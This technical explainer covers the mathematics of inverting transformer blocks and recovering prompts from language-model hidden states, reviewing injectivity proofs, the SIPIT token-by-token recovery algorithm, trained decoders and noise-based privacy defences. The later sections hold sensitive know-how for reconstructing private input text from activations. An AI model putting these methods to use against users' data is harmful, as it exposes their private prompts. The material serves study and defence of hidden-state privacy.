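Suppose u is a single number and both weights are 1. The neuron then outputs u²·sigmoid(u), and an output of 0.269 could come from −1, 0.64 or −4.14. A second neuron with a gate weight of −1 outputs −u²·sigmoid(−u), which resolves the ambiguity. The ratio of the two outputs, ignoring the sign, is e^u, so its logarithm is u. If we do this for every row of an invertible matrix, 2d gated neurons are enough to determine d inputs, which is also the minimum for ReLU. The hidden layer of a gated MLP is often three to four times as wide as the hidden state, so it has room for this arrangement, although training doesn't require it.

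Squared ReLU keeps exactly as much information as ReLU, because taking the square root of a positive output recovers the pre-activation. The proofs about which ReLU layers are injective therefore apply to it unchanged. Inverting squared ReLU is less stable, though, because the square root enlarges small errors near zero. An error of 0.0001 in an output near zero can become an error of about 0.01 in the recovered pre-activation.

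The matrix D can then map different outputs of the wide layer to the same vector. If m is 4d, its null space has at least 3d dimensions. This alone does not prove that D loses information, because the m products all come from the same d numbers and fill only a small part of the larger space. With the two neurons above, subtracting the second output from the first gives u², which is the same for 3 and −3, but adding them gives u²·(sigmoid(u) − sigmoid(−u)), which always rises with u and so determines it. The theorem that random projections preserve injectivity does not apply here, since it requires at least 2d + 1 numbers after the projection, and D leaves only d.

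There is a proof that an MLP with ReLU often loses information. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that two-layer MLPs with ReLU or GELU are not surjective for a non-negligible set of weights. Puthawala and colleagues note that a ReLU network with as many outputs as inputs can be injective only if it is also surjective, so a ReLU MLP with those weights cannot be injective either.

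### Normalisation

LayerNorm, the older kind of normalisation, subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (10, 20, 30) all into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). RMSNorm, which most current models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it discards only the hidden state's length and keeps its direction. Both then multiply each entry by a learned constant, which we can undo unless the constant is zero.

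RMSNorm keeps a trace of the length because it divides by √(r² + ε), where ε is a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. A hidden state with r = 1 comes out with a root mean square of 0.9999995 instead of 1, and in exact arithmetic we could calculate r from that number. But an error of 0.0000001 in the number changes the recovered r by about 10%. At r = 10, the difference from 1 is only 0.000000005, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the number to 1.

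Puthawala and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about whether normalisation destroys injectivity. Early in their paper, they say that batch, layer and group normalisation do not interfere with it, but in the detailed section they confirm this only for batch normalisation and for methods that rescale the weights. A trained network with batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training, so it applies the same invertible scaling to every input. LayerNorm calculates a new mean and standard deviation for each input, and they conclude in that section that "injectivity is lost". In an appendix, they restore injectivity by saving each mean and standard deviation. Their early remark is therefore wrong for LayerNorm unless those numbers are available.

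In a transformer, the skip connection carries the mean and the length past the normalisation. If the MLP's output were the same for all inputs, for example, we could subtract it from z and have y, with its length intact. But the skip connection can also remove information. An ungated MLP with 2d SiLU or GELU neurons, arranged in opposite pairs, can compute −u exactly, and the second half of the block is then

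z = y − Norm(y).

With RMSNorm, normalisation leaves a hidden state unchanged (apart from the effect of ε) if its root mean square is 1, so z is zero for every such state. These states form a sphere with d − 1 dimensions. Saving the length would not help, because it is the same for all of them.

### Attention

For each position, attention uses three matrices to turn the normalised hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Models usually run many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs with another matrix.

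An average does not determine the numbers that went into it. Suppose there are two positions with one number each, all the scores are equal, the values are the inputs themselves, and there is no normalisation. The inputs 1 and 5 give an output of 3 at both positions, and so do 2 and 4. With the skip connection, 1 and 5 give 4 and 8. The sum of these outputs is twice the sum of the inputs, so the average input must be 3, and subtracting it from each output recovers 1 and 5. This requires both outputs, because the 4 alone could also have come from 2 and 2.

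The sign of the values also matters. If each value is minus the input, the block subtracts the average from each input, so the inputs 1 and 5 give the same outputs, −2 and 2, as the inputs 2 and 6.

Language models that generate text use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so we can solve for the inputs in order. In the example with positive values, the first position attends only to itself, so its output is 1 + 1 = 2, and halving it recovers the 1. The second output is 5 + 3 = 8. Since we know the first input, we can solve x₂ + (1 + x₂)/2 = 8 to get x₂ = 5. In a real model, each step has d equations in d unknowns, and any error in an early recovered hidden state also affects the scores and values for all later positions.

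Jiang and Haghtalab use this order in a proof about linear attention, a faster variant without softmax. In the simplest version, the first output depends on the cube of the first input's length, so a cube root recovers that length. Each later position gives a cubic equation whose coefficients depend on the inputs already found. They prove that for almost all weights, these equations have a solution for almost every output, though there can be several solutions when the vectors are long.

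### How much attention can stretch differences

The fixed-point iteration x ← y − f(x) always converges to the input if the Lipschitz constant of f is below 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. A position whose input is 0 has a score of 0 with every position, so its output is the average of the inputs. If we raise that input slightly, the weights shift towards the larger inputs, and the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the inputs plus 1/n, where n is the number of positions. For the inputs 0, −10 and 10, this rate is 67. For 0, −100 and 100, it is about 6,667.

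Attention can stretch differences between inputs much more than softmax alone can, because its scores are products of two inputs and the resulting weights multiply a third. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax at least halves any difference between two lists of scores, so softmax does not cause the stretching. The paper reports measured factors of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3.

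Normalisation limits the size of the inputs, which makes the Lipschitz constant of self-attention finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that the constant then grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. It grows this way when many tokens attend to the same one. A small change in that token's value then appears in up to n outputs, and the combined change is up to √n times as large as the original. If the value matrix is the identity, the worst-case constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 at realistic text lengths, which is above 1 from six tokens onwards.

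Typical text is less extreme. In BERT, the local constant grew roughly with the fourth root of n, so a text 16 times as long doubled it. Trained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded the √n rate, apparently because longer texts also produced larger inputs to the attention layer. These figures leave out normalisation, which is very sensitive to differences between hidden states near zero. RMSNorm can multiply those differences by up to 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

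The √n growth comes from one position's influence on many others, so it matters less in causal models, where we can solve the positions in order. At each position, the earlier inputs are already known, and the iteration depends only on how strongly that position affects its own output. That effect can still be large because of the variance term.

Kim and colleagues tested the iteration on attention layers with a skip connection, using random weights and 64 positions of 64 numbers each. They multiplied the attention output by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and set the inputs to zero at one position, because their proof suggested the iteration could fail there. It did not recover the inputs. They describe standard attention as not invertible in practice, but acknowledge that it could be invertible even without a guarantee. As with the ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the failure does not show that two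 different inputs produce the same output.

They also designed an alternative, L2 attention, which bases its scores on the distance between query and key instead of their dot product. It has a finite Lipschitz constant for any text length, and dividing its output by a bound on that constant makes the attention step invertible. When predicting text one character at a time, a transformer with standard attention reached a loss of 1.017 with eight layers. The invertible version did worse, with a loss of 1.079 with eight layers and 1.029 with sixteen.

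In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the Lipschitz constant of whole language models. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. This bound is a product of worst cases for every component, and the activations they measured were far below it. The largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

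A bound of 10 for the whole model is also much stricter than invertibility requires. In a model with 12 blocks, if every attention and MLP branch has a Lipschitz constant just below 1, every block is invertible, but the bound for the whole model can be as high as 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The experiment shows how hard it is to guarantee small constants in transformers, but it doesn't measure how much performance a transformer would lose by being made invertible.

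### Every output has an input, and some have several

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that x + f(Norm(x)) is surjective for any continuous function f. Both halves of the block have this form, so for any list of output vectors, there are input vectors that produce it. The same is true of a stack of such blocks.

The proof is short. Norm(x) has a limited size, so f(Norm(x)) can never be longer than some number M. To find an input for the output y, we need a point where

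x = y − f(Norm(x)).

The right-hand side is never longer than M plus the length of y, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that maps a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, a point it maps to itself. Such a point is the input we want. The fixed-point iteration tries to solve the same equation, but Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a solution exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one or show that there is only one.

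For example, let x be a single number and let f(u) be −u, so that the block computes x − Norm(x). With RMSNorm, Norm(x) is close to 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, except very near zero. The inputs 1.5, −0.5, and about −0.0006 then all give 0.5. A gated MLP can cause the same problem. With a gate weight of −2 and a value weight of −1, the inputs 1 and −0.524 both give 1.238.

The output 0.5 has three preimages rather than two because, if f is smooth, a typical output of such a block has an odd number of preimages. Shrinking f gradually to zero turns the block into the identity, where every output has one preimage. As f shrinks, preimages of a typical output can appear or disappear only in pairs, so their number stays odd.

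Ambiguity is a problem mainly for hidden states with a small root mean square. Let M now be the largest root mean square that f can output, and L the Lipschitz constant of f on normalised vectors. Every preimage of y is within M of y in root mean square distance. If x has root mean square r, a change in x changes the RMSNorm output by at most 1/r times as much. If the root mean square of y is greater than M + L, then f(Norm(x)) changes more slowly than x everywhere within M of y, so y has exactly one preimage and the fixed-point iteration finds it. For x − Norm(x), M and L are both 1, so any output above 2 has a single preimage, and an output of 5, for example, can only come from 6.

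The theorem depends on ε, although Jiang and Haghtalab leave it out of their formulas and write that this does not affect the proofs. Without ε, x + Norm(x) is greater than 1 for positive numbers, less than −1 for negative ones and undefined at zero, so no input gives 0.5. With ε, an input of about 0.0006 gives 0.5. The theorem also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The output jumps when the router switches from one MLP to another, so f is not continuous, and there can be values that no input produces.

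Because the block is surjective, every hidden state has an input that produces it exactly, even if someone added noise to the hidden state or made it up. Finding such an input is therefore no evidence that the hidden state is genuine. The input is a list of vectors and may not correspond to any text.

### Attempts to invert trained blocks

Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated their result on GPT-2 by finding input vectors for which the last layer's output decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. The sentence could not have been in GPT-2's training data. Many different outputs decode to the same words, and the search only had to reach one of them. The experiment therefore shows that the search for an input can succeed on a trained transformer, but not that it recovers the original input.

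Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, estimates earlier activations from later ones without a search. The method works backwards in stages. Each stage passes the later activations through the derivatives that training uses, then corrects the result with matrices fitted to several thousand examples. For images, Shu reports the cosine similarity between the estimated and original pixels, which is 1 if they differ only by a constant factor and about 0 for unrelated images. The average was 0.938 for ResNet18, a convolutional network, and 0.702 and 0.504 for two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin-T. Shu uses this similarity to describe resemblance, not to judge whether the inversion is correct, and notes that a low value does not by itself mean that the inversion failed.

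The method also uses derivatives from the original image's pass through the network, so these numbers do not measure how much of the image the later activations contain. To test the derivatives' effect, Shu combined the activations of one image with the derivatives from another. On ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 to the image that supplied the derivatives and 0.034 to the one that supplied the activations. On ViT-B/32, the figures were 0.692 and 0.016. Most of the recovered image therefore came from the derivatives, which someone who has only the later activations would not have. Shu states that the method is not meant to reconstruct the input from a compressed code.

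For comparison, Shu also ran an ordinary search that started from noise and used only the later activations. On 16 images, it matched ResNet18's activations with a similarity of 0.958, but the images it found had a similarity of 0.035 to the originals. Searches from different starting points also ended at very different images. This suggests that many images produce nearly the same activations, although a similarity of 0.958 is far from exact, and ResNet18 is not a transformer.

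Shu estimated the vectors that entered the first layer of GPT-2 small from the layer 6 attention output for the last of 16 tokens. When the last word was ambiguous, 35% of the estimate's squared length fell on the words that clarified it, compared with 16% for random sets of words in similar positions. These percentages measure how much of the estimate falls on those words, not how close the estimate is to the original vectors.

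None of these experiments gives a solver only the output of one block in a trained language model and measures how far the recovered hidden states are from the true ones. Kim and colleagues come closest, but they tested attention without normalisation or an MLP, on inputs chosen to be difficult. A proper test would also start the solver from many different points to see whether it finds more than one input. Measuring M and L would also help to show how many real hidden states are long enough to have a single preimage.

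## Recovering text from the hidden states of language models

Normalisation, attention and the MLP can each give the same output for different vectors. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, with probability 1, a whole language model gives any two different prompts different hidden states. Both can be true because a transformer block accepts any list of real numbers, while a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 at once, so it can receive only a finite number of different prompts, about 10^4814.

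The theorem is about hidden states, not the text a model writes, so many prompts can lead to the same answer, such as "yes", without contradicting it. According to *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, an explainer that shares the paper's title, thousands of people missed this distinction and posted ChatGPT screenshots as supposed disproofs.

### Why a finite set of prompts is easier

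Suppose a model has a single weight w and only two possible prompts, which it represents as x = −1 and x = −2. Its hidden state is SiLU(wx). With w = 1, the hidden states are −0.269 and −0.238. The two prompts share a hidden state only if SiLU(−w) = SiLU(−2w), which happens at w = 0 and at w = log(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. If we draw w from a normal distribution, the probability of drawing exactly either value is zero.

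If x could be any real number, every w would have collisions. At w = 1, for example, −0.545 and −2.396 both give about −0.2. Each pair of inputs collides only at isolated values of w, but there are so many pairs that their collisions together cover every value. A finite set of prompts has only finitely many pairs, so almost every w avoids all their collisions.

With ReLU in place of SiLU, both prompts would give 0 for every positive w, so a random w would make them collide half the time.

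### The proof

Nikolaou and colleagues fix the prompt and treat the hidden state at the last position as a function of the model's weights. They show that this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials, SiLU and GELU are analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. Normalisation is analytic too, because the constant ε keeps the number under the square root positive.

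An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. In the example, SiLU(−w) − SiLU(−2w) is zero at only two points. The same expression with ReLU is zero on a half-line but not everywhere, which is impossible for an analytic function.

The squared distance between two prompts' last hidden states is analytic in the weights, so it is enough to find one set of weights for which it is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off attention and the MLPs. The last hidden state is then the last token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) plus a vector for its position, and we can choose these vectors so that the sums differ. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, we can make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to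 the first token that differs and copy its vector.

Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of weights with measure zero. The union of finitely many such sets also has measure zero, so random starting weights fall outside all of them with probability 1.

Training could still move the weights into a collision. A step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose the loss in the one-weight example is ½(w − c)², where c is the collision value of about 0.881. With η = 1, a single step moves every w to c. With η = 0.5, each step halves the distance between w and c, so w never reaches c unless it starts there.

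Nikolaou and colleagues rule out a collapse like the one with η = 1 by using the determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives. This determinant is also analytic, and they find a point where it is not zero, so it is nonzero almost everywhere. Wherever it is nonzero, a step can stretch or bend a small region of weights but cannot flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the probability that the weights cause a collision is therefore still zero.

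The theorem does not guarantee any minimum distance between hidden states. After 50 steps with η = 0.5, w is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of the collision value. The two hidden states still differ in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers could not represent the difference.

The proof assumes a causal model with analytic components, a limited prompt length, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and finitely many gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1. It holds for any choice of training examples at each step. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

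Most developers train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) argues that the result also holds for Adam and for the hidden states of every layer. However, the common practices of limiting the size of gradients and updating the weights in low precision can each break the guarantee.

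### ReLU, routers and rounding

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them use analytic activation functions. But seven of the 18, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss, are not analytic as a whole, because they are mixture-of-experts models, whose output jumps when the router switches to a different MLP. The survey leaves out Nemotron-H, which uses squared ReLU.

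The explainer overstates the opposite case when it says that a model with ReLU "will not be injective". The proof does not cover such a model, but this does not show that collisions occur. In the one-weight example, adding a skip connection fixes the problem. If the hidden state is x + ReLU(wx), the prompts −1 and −2 collide only at w = −1.

A similar argument works for a whole transformer with random weights. If we fix which ReLU neurons are active for each of the two prompts, each ReLU becomes either z or 0, so the formula for the distance is analytic. Setting the output matrices of all MLPs to zero leaves the model from the proof that uses only embeddings and attention, which can separate the prompts. Each pattern of active neurons therefore allows collisions only on a set of measure zero, and because there are finitely many patterns, the set of all collisions also has measure zero. For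 squared ReLU we use z² instead of z, and for a router we also fix which experts each token goes to. The argument covers only the model before training. Von Strauss mentions a different mathematical framework that could handle ReLU but does not develop it.

Rounding is a more serious problem. A computer stores each weight as one of finitely many values, so a set of measure zero can have a positive probability. Rounding can even make collisions certain. The last hidden state of GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits in a 16-bit format, so it can take at most 2^12,288 values. There are about 2^15,992 prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some of them must have the same last hidden state.

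In a 32-bit format, GPT-2's hidden state has 24,576 bits, which is enough for every possible prompt to have its own state. In Llama-3.1-8B, some prompts must share a state even at 32 bits. Its hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits, while a prompt that fills the model's window of about 128,000 tokens can take about 2.2 million bits to specify. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, though, so the collisions may never involve text that anyone would write.

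The hidden states of all positions together have ample room to encode a prompt, because each additional token adds its own vector. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that a transformer with precision ε, whose input vectors have d entries of size at most r, can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs of length m. For realistic values, this limit is far larger than the number of token sequences, so it does not by itself force any two prompts to be indistinguishable.

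### Looking for collisions

To test the theorem on trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They compared the last hidden states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model and layer, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. The table shows the smallest distance between any two prompts.

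| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances grow with depth, but so does the length of the hidden states. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the hidden states, they stayed roughly constant, so the growth does not mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

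Five billion pairs are a tiny sample of all possible pairs, and most are an easy test because two unrelated texts are unlikely to have hidden states that nearly match across hundreds of numbers. The closest pairs are more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, these were usually pieces of code that differed only in the blank lines at the end.

In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different 50-token passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was always "dog", but in Mistral-7B the hidden states at the final token were at least 0.012 apart in the first layer and at least 3.494 apart in the last. The hidden state therefore contained information about the earlier text that did not affect the predicted word.

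They also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and compared the results. Again they found no collisions. They call this test exhaustive and report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma 3-1B, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2 Small, the other model tested, would have only about 13 billion pairs in total. The test is exhaustive only for the one added token, as the explainer also points out.

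Storing the weights with 4 or 8 bits did not cause collisions either. Nikolaou and colleagues write that doing so more than doubled the smallest distance, but their figures show this in only four of six cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the last layer was 2.281 with 4-bit weights and 1.274 at full precision. The paper also gives 0.620 for the full-precision model, so the size of the effect is unclear.

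Rounding the hidden states themselves does more harm. Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss spaced the 16 rounding levels evenly across the layer's range, so a few very large entries could make the gaps too wide to tell the smaller entries apart. Rounding cannot make two prompts collide if it moves each hidden state by less than half the smallest distance between any two hidden states.

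### SIPIT: testing one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of every position in one layer. It needs the model's weights up to that layer.

Because attention is causal, the first hidden state depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries different tokens in the first position, running the model forwards on each, until one reproduces the given hidden state. It keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position in turn. Recovering a prompt of 20 GPT-2 tokens takes at most 20 × 50,257 tests, or about a million. Guessing the whole prompt at once would mean searching about 10⁹⁴ possibilities.

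Gradients make the search much faster. SIPIT replaces the unknown token with a vector that can take any value, then uses the gradient to move that vector slightly so that the hidden state gets closer to the target. It then tests the untried token nearest to the vector. If that token fails, it moves the vector again.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing tokens in random order was also 100% accurate but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient method that Nikolaou and colleagues adapted to this task, recovered no prompts.

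SIPIT also recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens each from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. It tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama. On GPT-2, it was as accurate for random tokens as for natural text, and slightly faster for the random tokens, so it does not rely on the prompt resembling natural text.

Small errors in the hidden states do not prevent recovery of the text if they are less than half the distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 1,000 one-token continuations of the same prompt. The closest two were on average 1.85 apart in the first layer and 4.64 in the last, so the text could usually be recovered despite errors of up to about 0.9 and 2.3. These limits would be lower if the candidates included the whole vocabulary.

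Once SIPIT has recovered the text, we can run the model forwards on it to get the activations of every earlier layer. This doesn't require inverting any transformer block, just as a coupling layer can be inverted without inverting the functions inside it.

This works only if the hidden states came from text. Finitely many prompts produce finitely many hidden states, so almost every vector of the same length matches no prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that this applies to steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. Almost surely, no prompt produces the steered states. The theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab implies that some list of input vectors does produce such a state, but those vectors are not token embeddings, so SIPIT would try the whole vocabulary and find no match.

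### Checking only at the end of the search

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also recover one token at a time but test real tokens only at the end. For each position, they adjust a vector by gradient descent until it reproduces the hidden state or the steps run out. They then test the tokens nearest to that vector and accept the first that fits, or the nearest if none fits. The table gives their results with GPT-2 Small on ten-token prompts from web pages.

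| Maximum steps | Candidate tokens | Prompts tested | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the rise in recovered prompts from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider candidate search, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test, 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84% of the prompts, so the extra steps may account for more than half of the improvement. Testing 10,000 candidates also involves trying up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

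The newer method's failures came from its search, not from missing information, since SIPIT recovered 100% on the same 100 prompts. The newer method's two larger settings recovered 73% and 96%. SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 and 30.6 seconds for those settings, because it tests a token after each step and stops as soon as one fits.

In the run that recovered 66.9% of the prompts, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began with a space. The tokens that failed most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that common words have many close neighbours among the embeddings, so a small error leads to the wrong token. They suggest that names, technical terms and random passwords are easier to recover.

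This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The figures are counts of failures, not failure rates, and these tokens are among the most common in English. One mistake can also cause others, because the search for every later token then starts from the wrong text. About 149 prompts failed, averaging 3.6 wrong tokens each.

The method shows whether a recovery has worked. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered text through the model, the total error was about 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and roughly ten billion times larger for incorrect ones. Because different prompts almost never have the same hidden states, a match is strong evidence that the recovered prompt is the original, which was not the case with the digit classifiers of Pattichis and colleagues.

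### With only the last hidden state

The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, at least in exact arithmetic. SIPIT cannot recover the prompt from that state alone, because the state depends on all the tokens at once and gives no way to confirm the first token before guessing the others. The prompt is therefore unique but hard to find, like the answer to the hash in the Jane Street puzzle, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

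Trained decoders can recover part of the text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) used a small network to turn the last hidden state into input vectors for a second language model, which writes its best guess at the text. They trained the network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 1,000 others, each 16 tokens long. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B. The decoder usually got the topic right, with scores from 0.86 to 0.92. With longer passages, it recovered a smaller share of the words but still much of the meaning.

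Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, also found that a trained decoder reconstructed text well from the hidden states at all positions in Llama-3.1-8B, but less well from the hidden state at a single position. They write that inversion "is not lossless", which describes how well trained decoders perform and does not contradict the theorem. A better decoder might recover more, so both studies' results are lower limits on what a single hidden state contains.

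*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output probabilities. Under the same assumptions, the exact probabilities of all possible next tokens would also identify the prompt. The extension does not apply to the text a model writes, which contains only the chosen tokens and not their probabilities.

Picking the right prompt from a list is much easier than reconstructing it without one. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested how well random noise prevents an attacker from picking correctly. The simulated attacker had a list of 500 passages and one noisy hidden state from a middle layer of Mistral-7B. When Bell added noise in only 128 carefully chosen directions, an attacker who picked the passage with the nearest hidden state was right 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other kinds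 of noise that disturbed the model's predictions equally. But an attacker who knew which directions were noisy and gave them less weight was right every time.

Bell tried 1,536 noise settings, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderately good predictions. One scheme stopped every attack by adding noise to all the numbers in the hidden state, with more where the noise affected predictions less. A decoder that used a whole sequence of hidden states exactly recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts when there was no noise, but none under this scheme.
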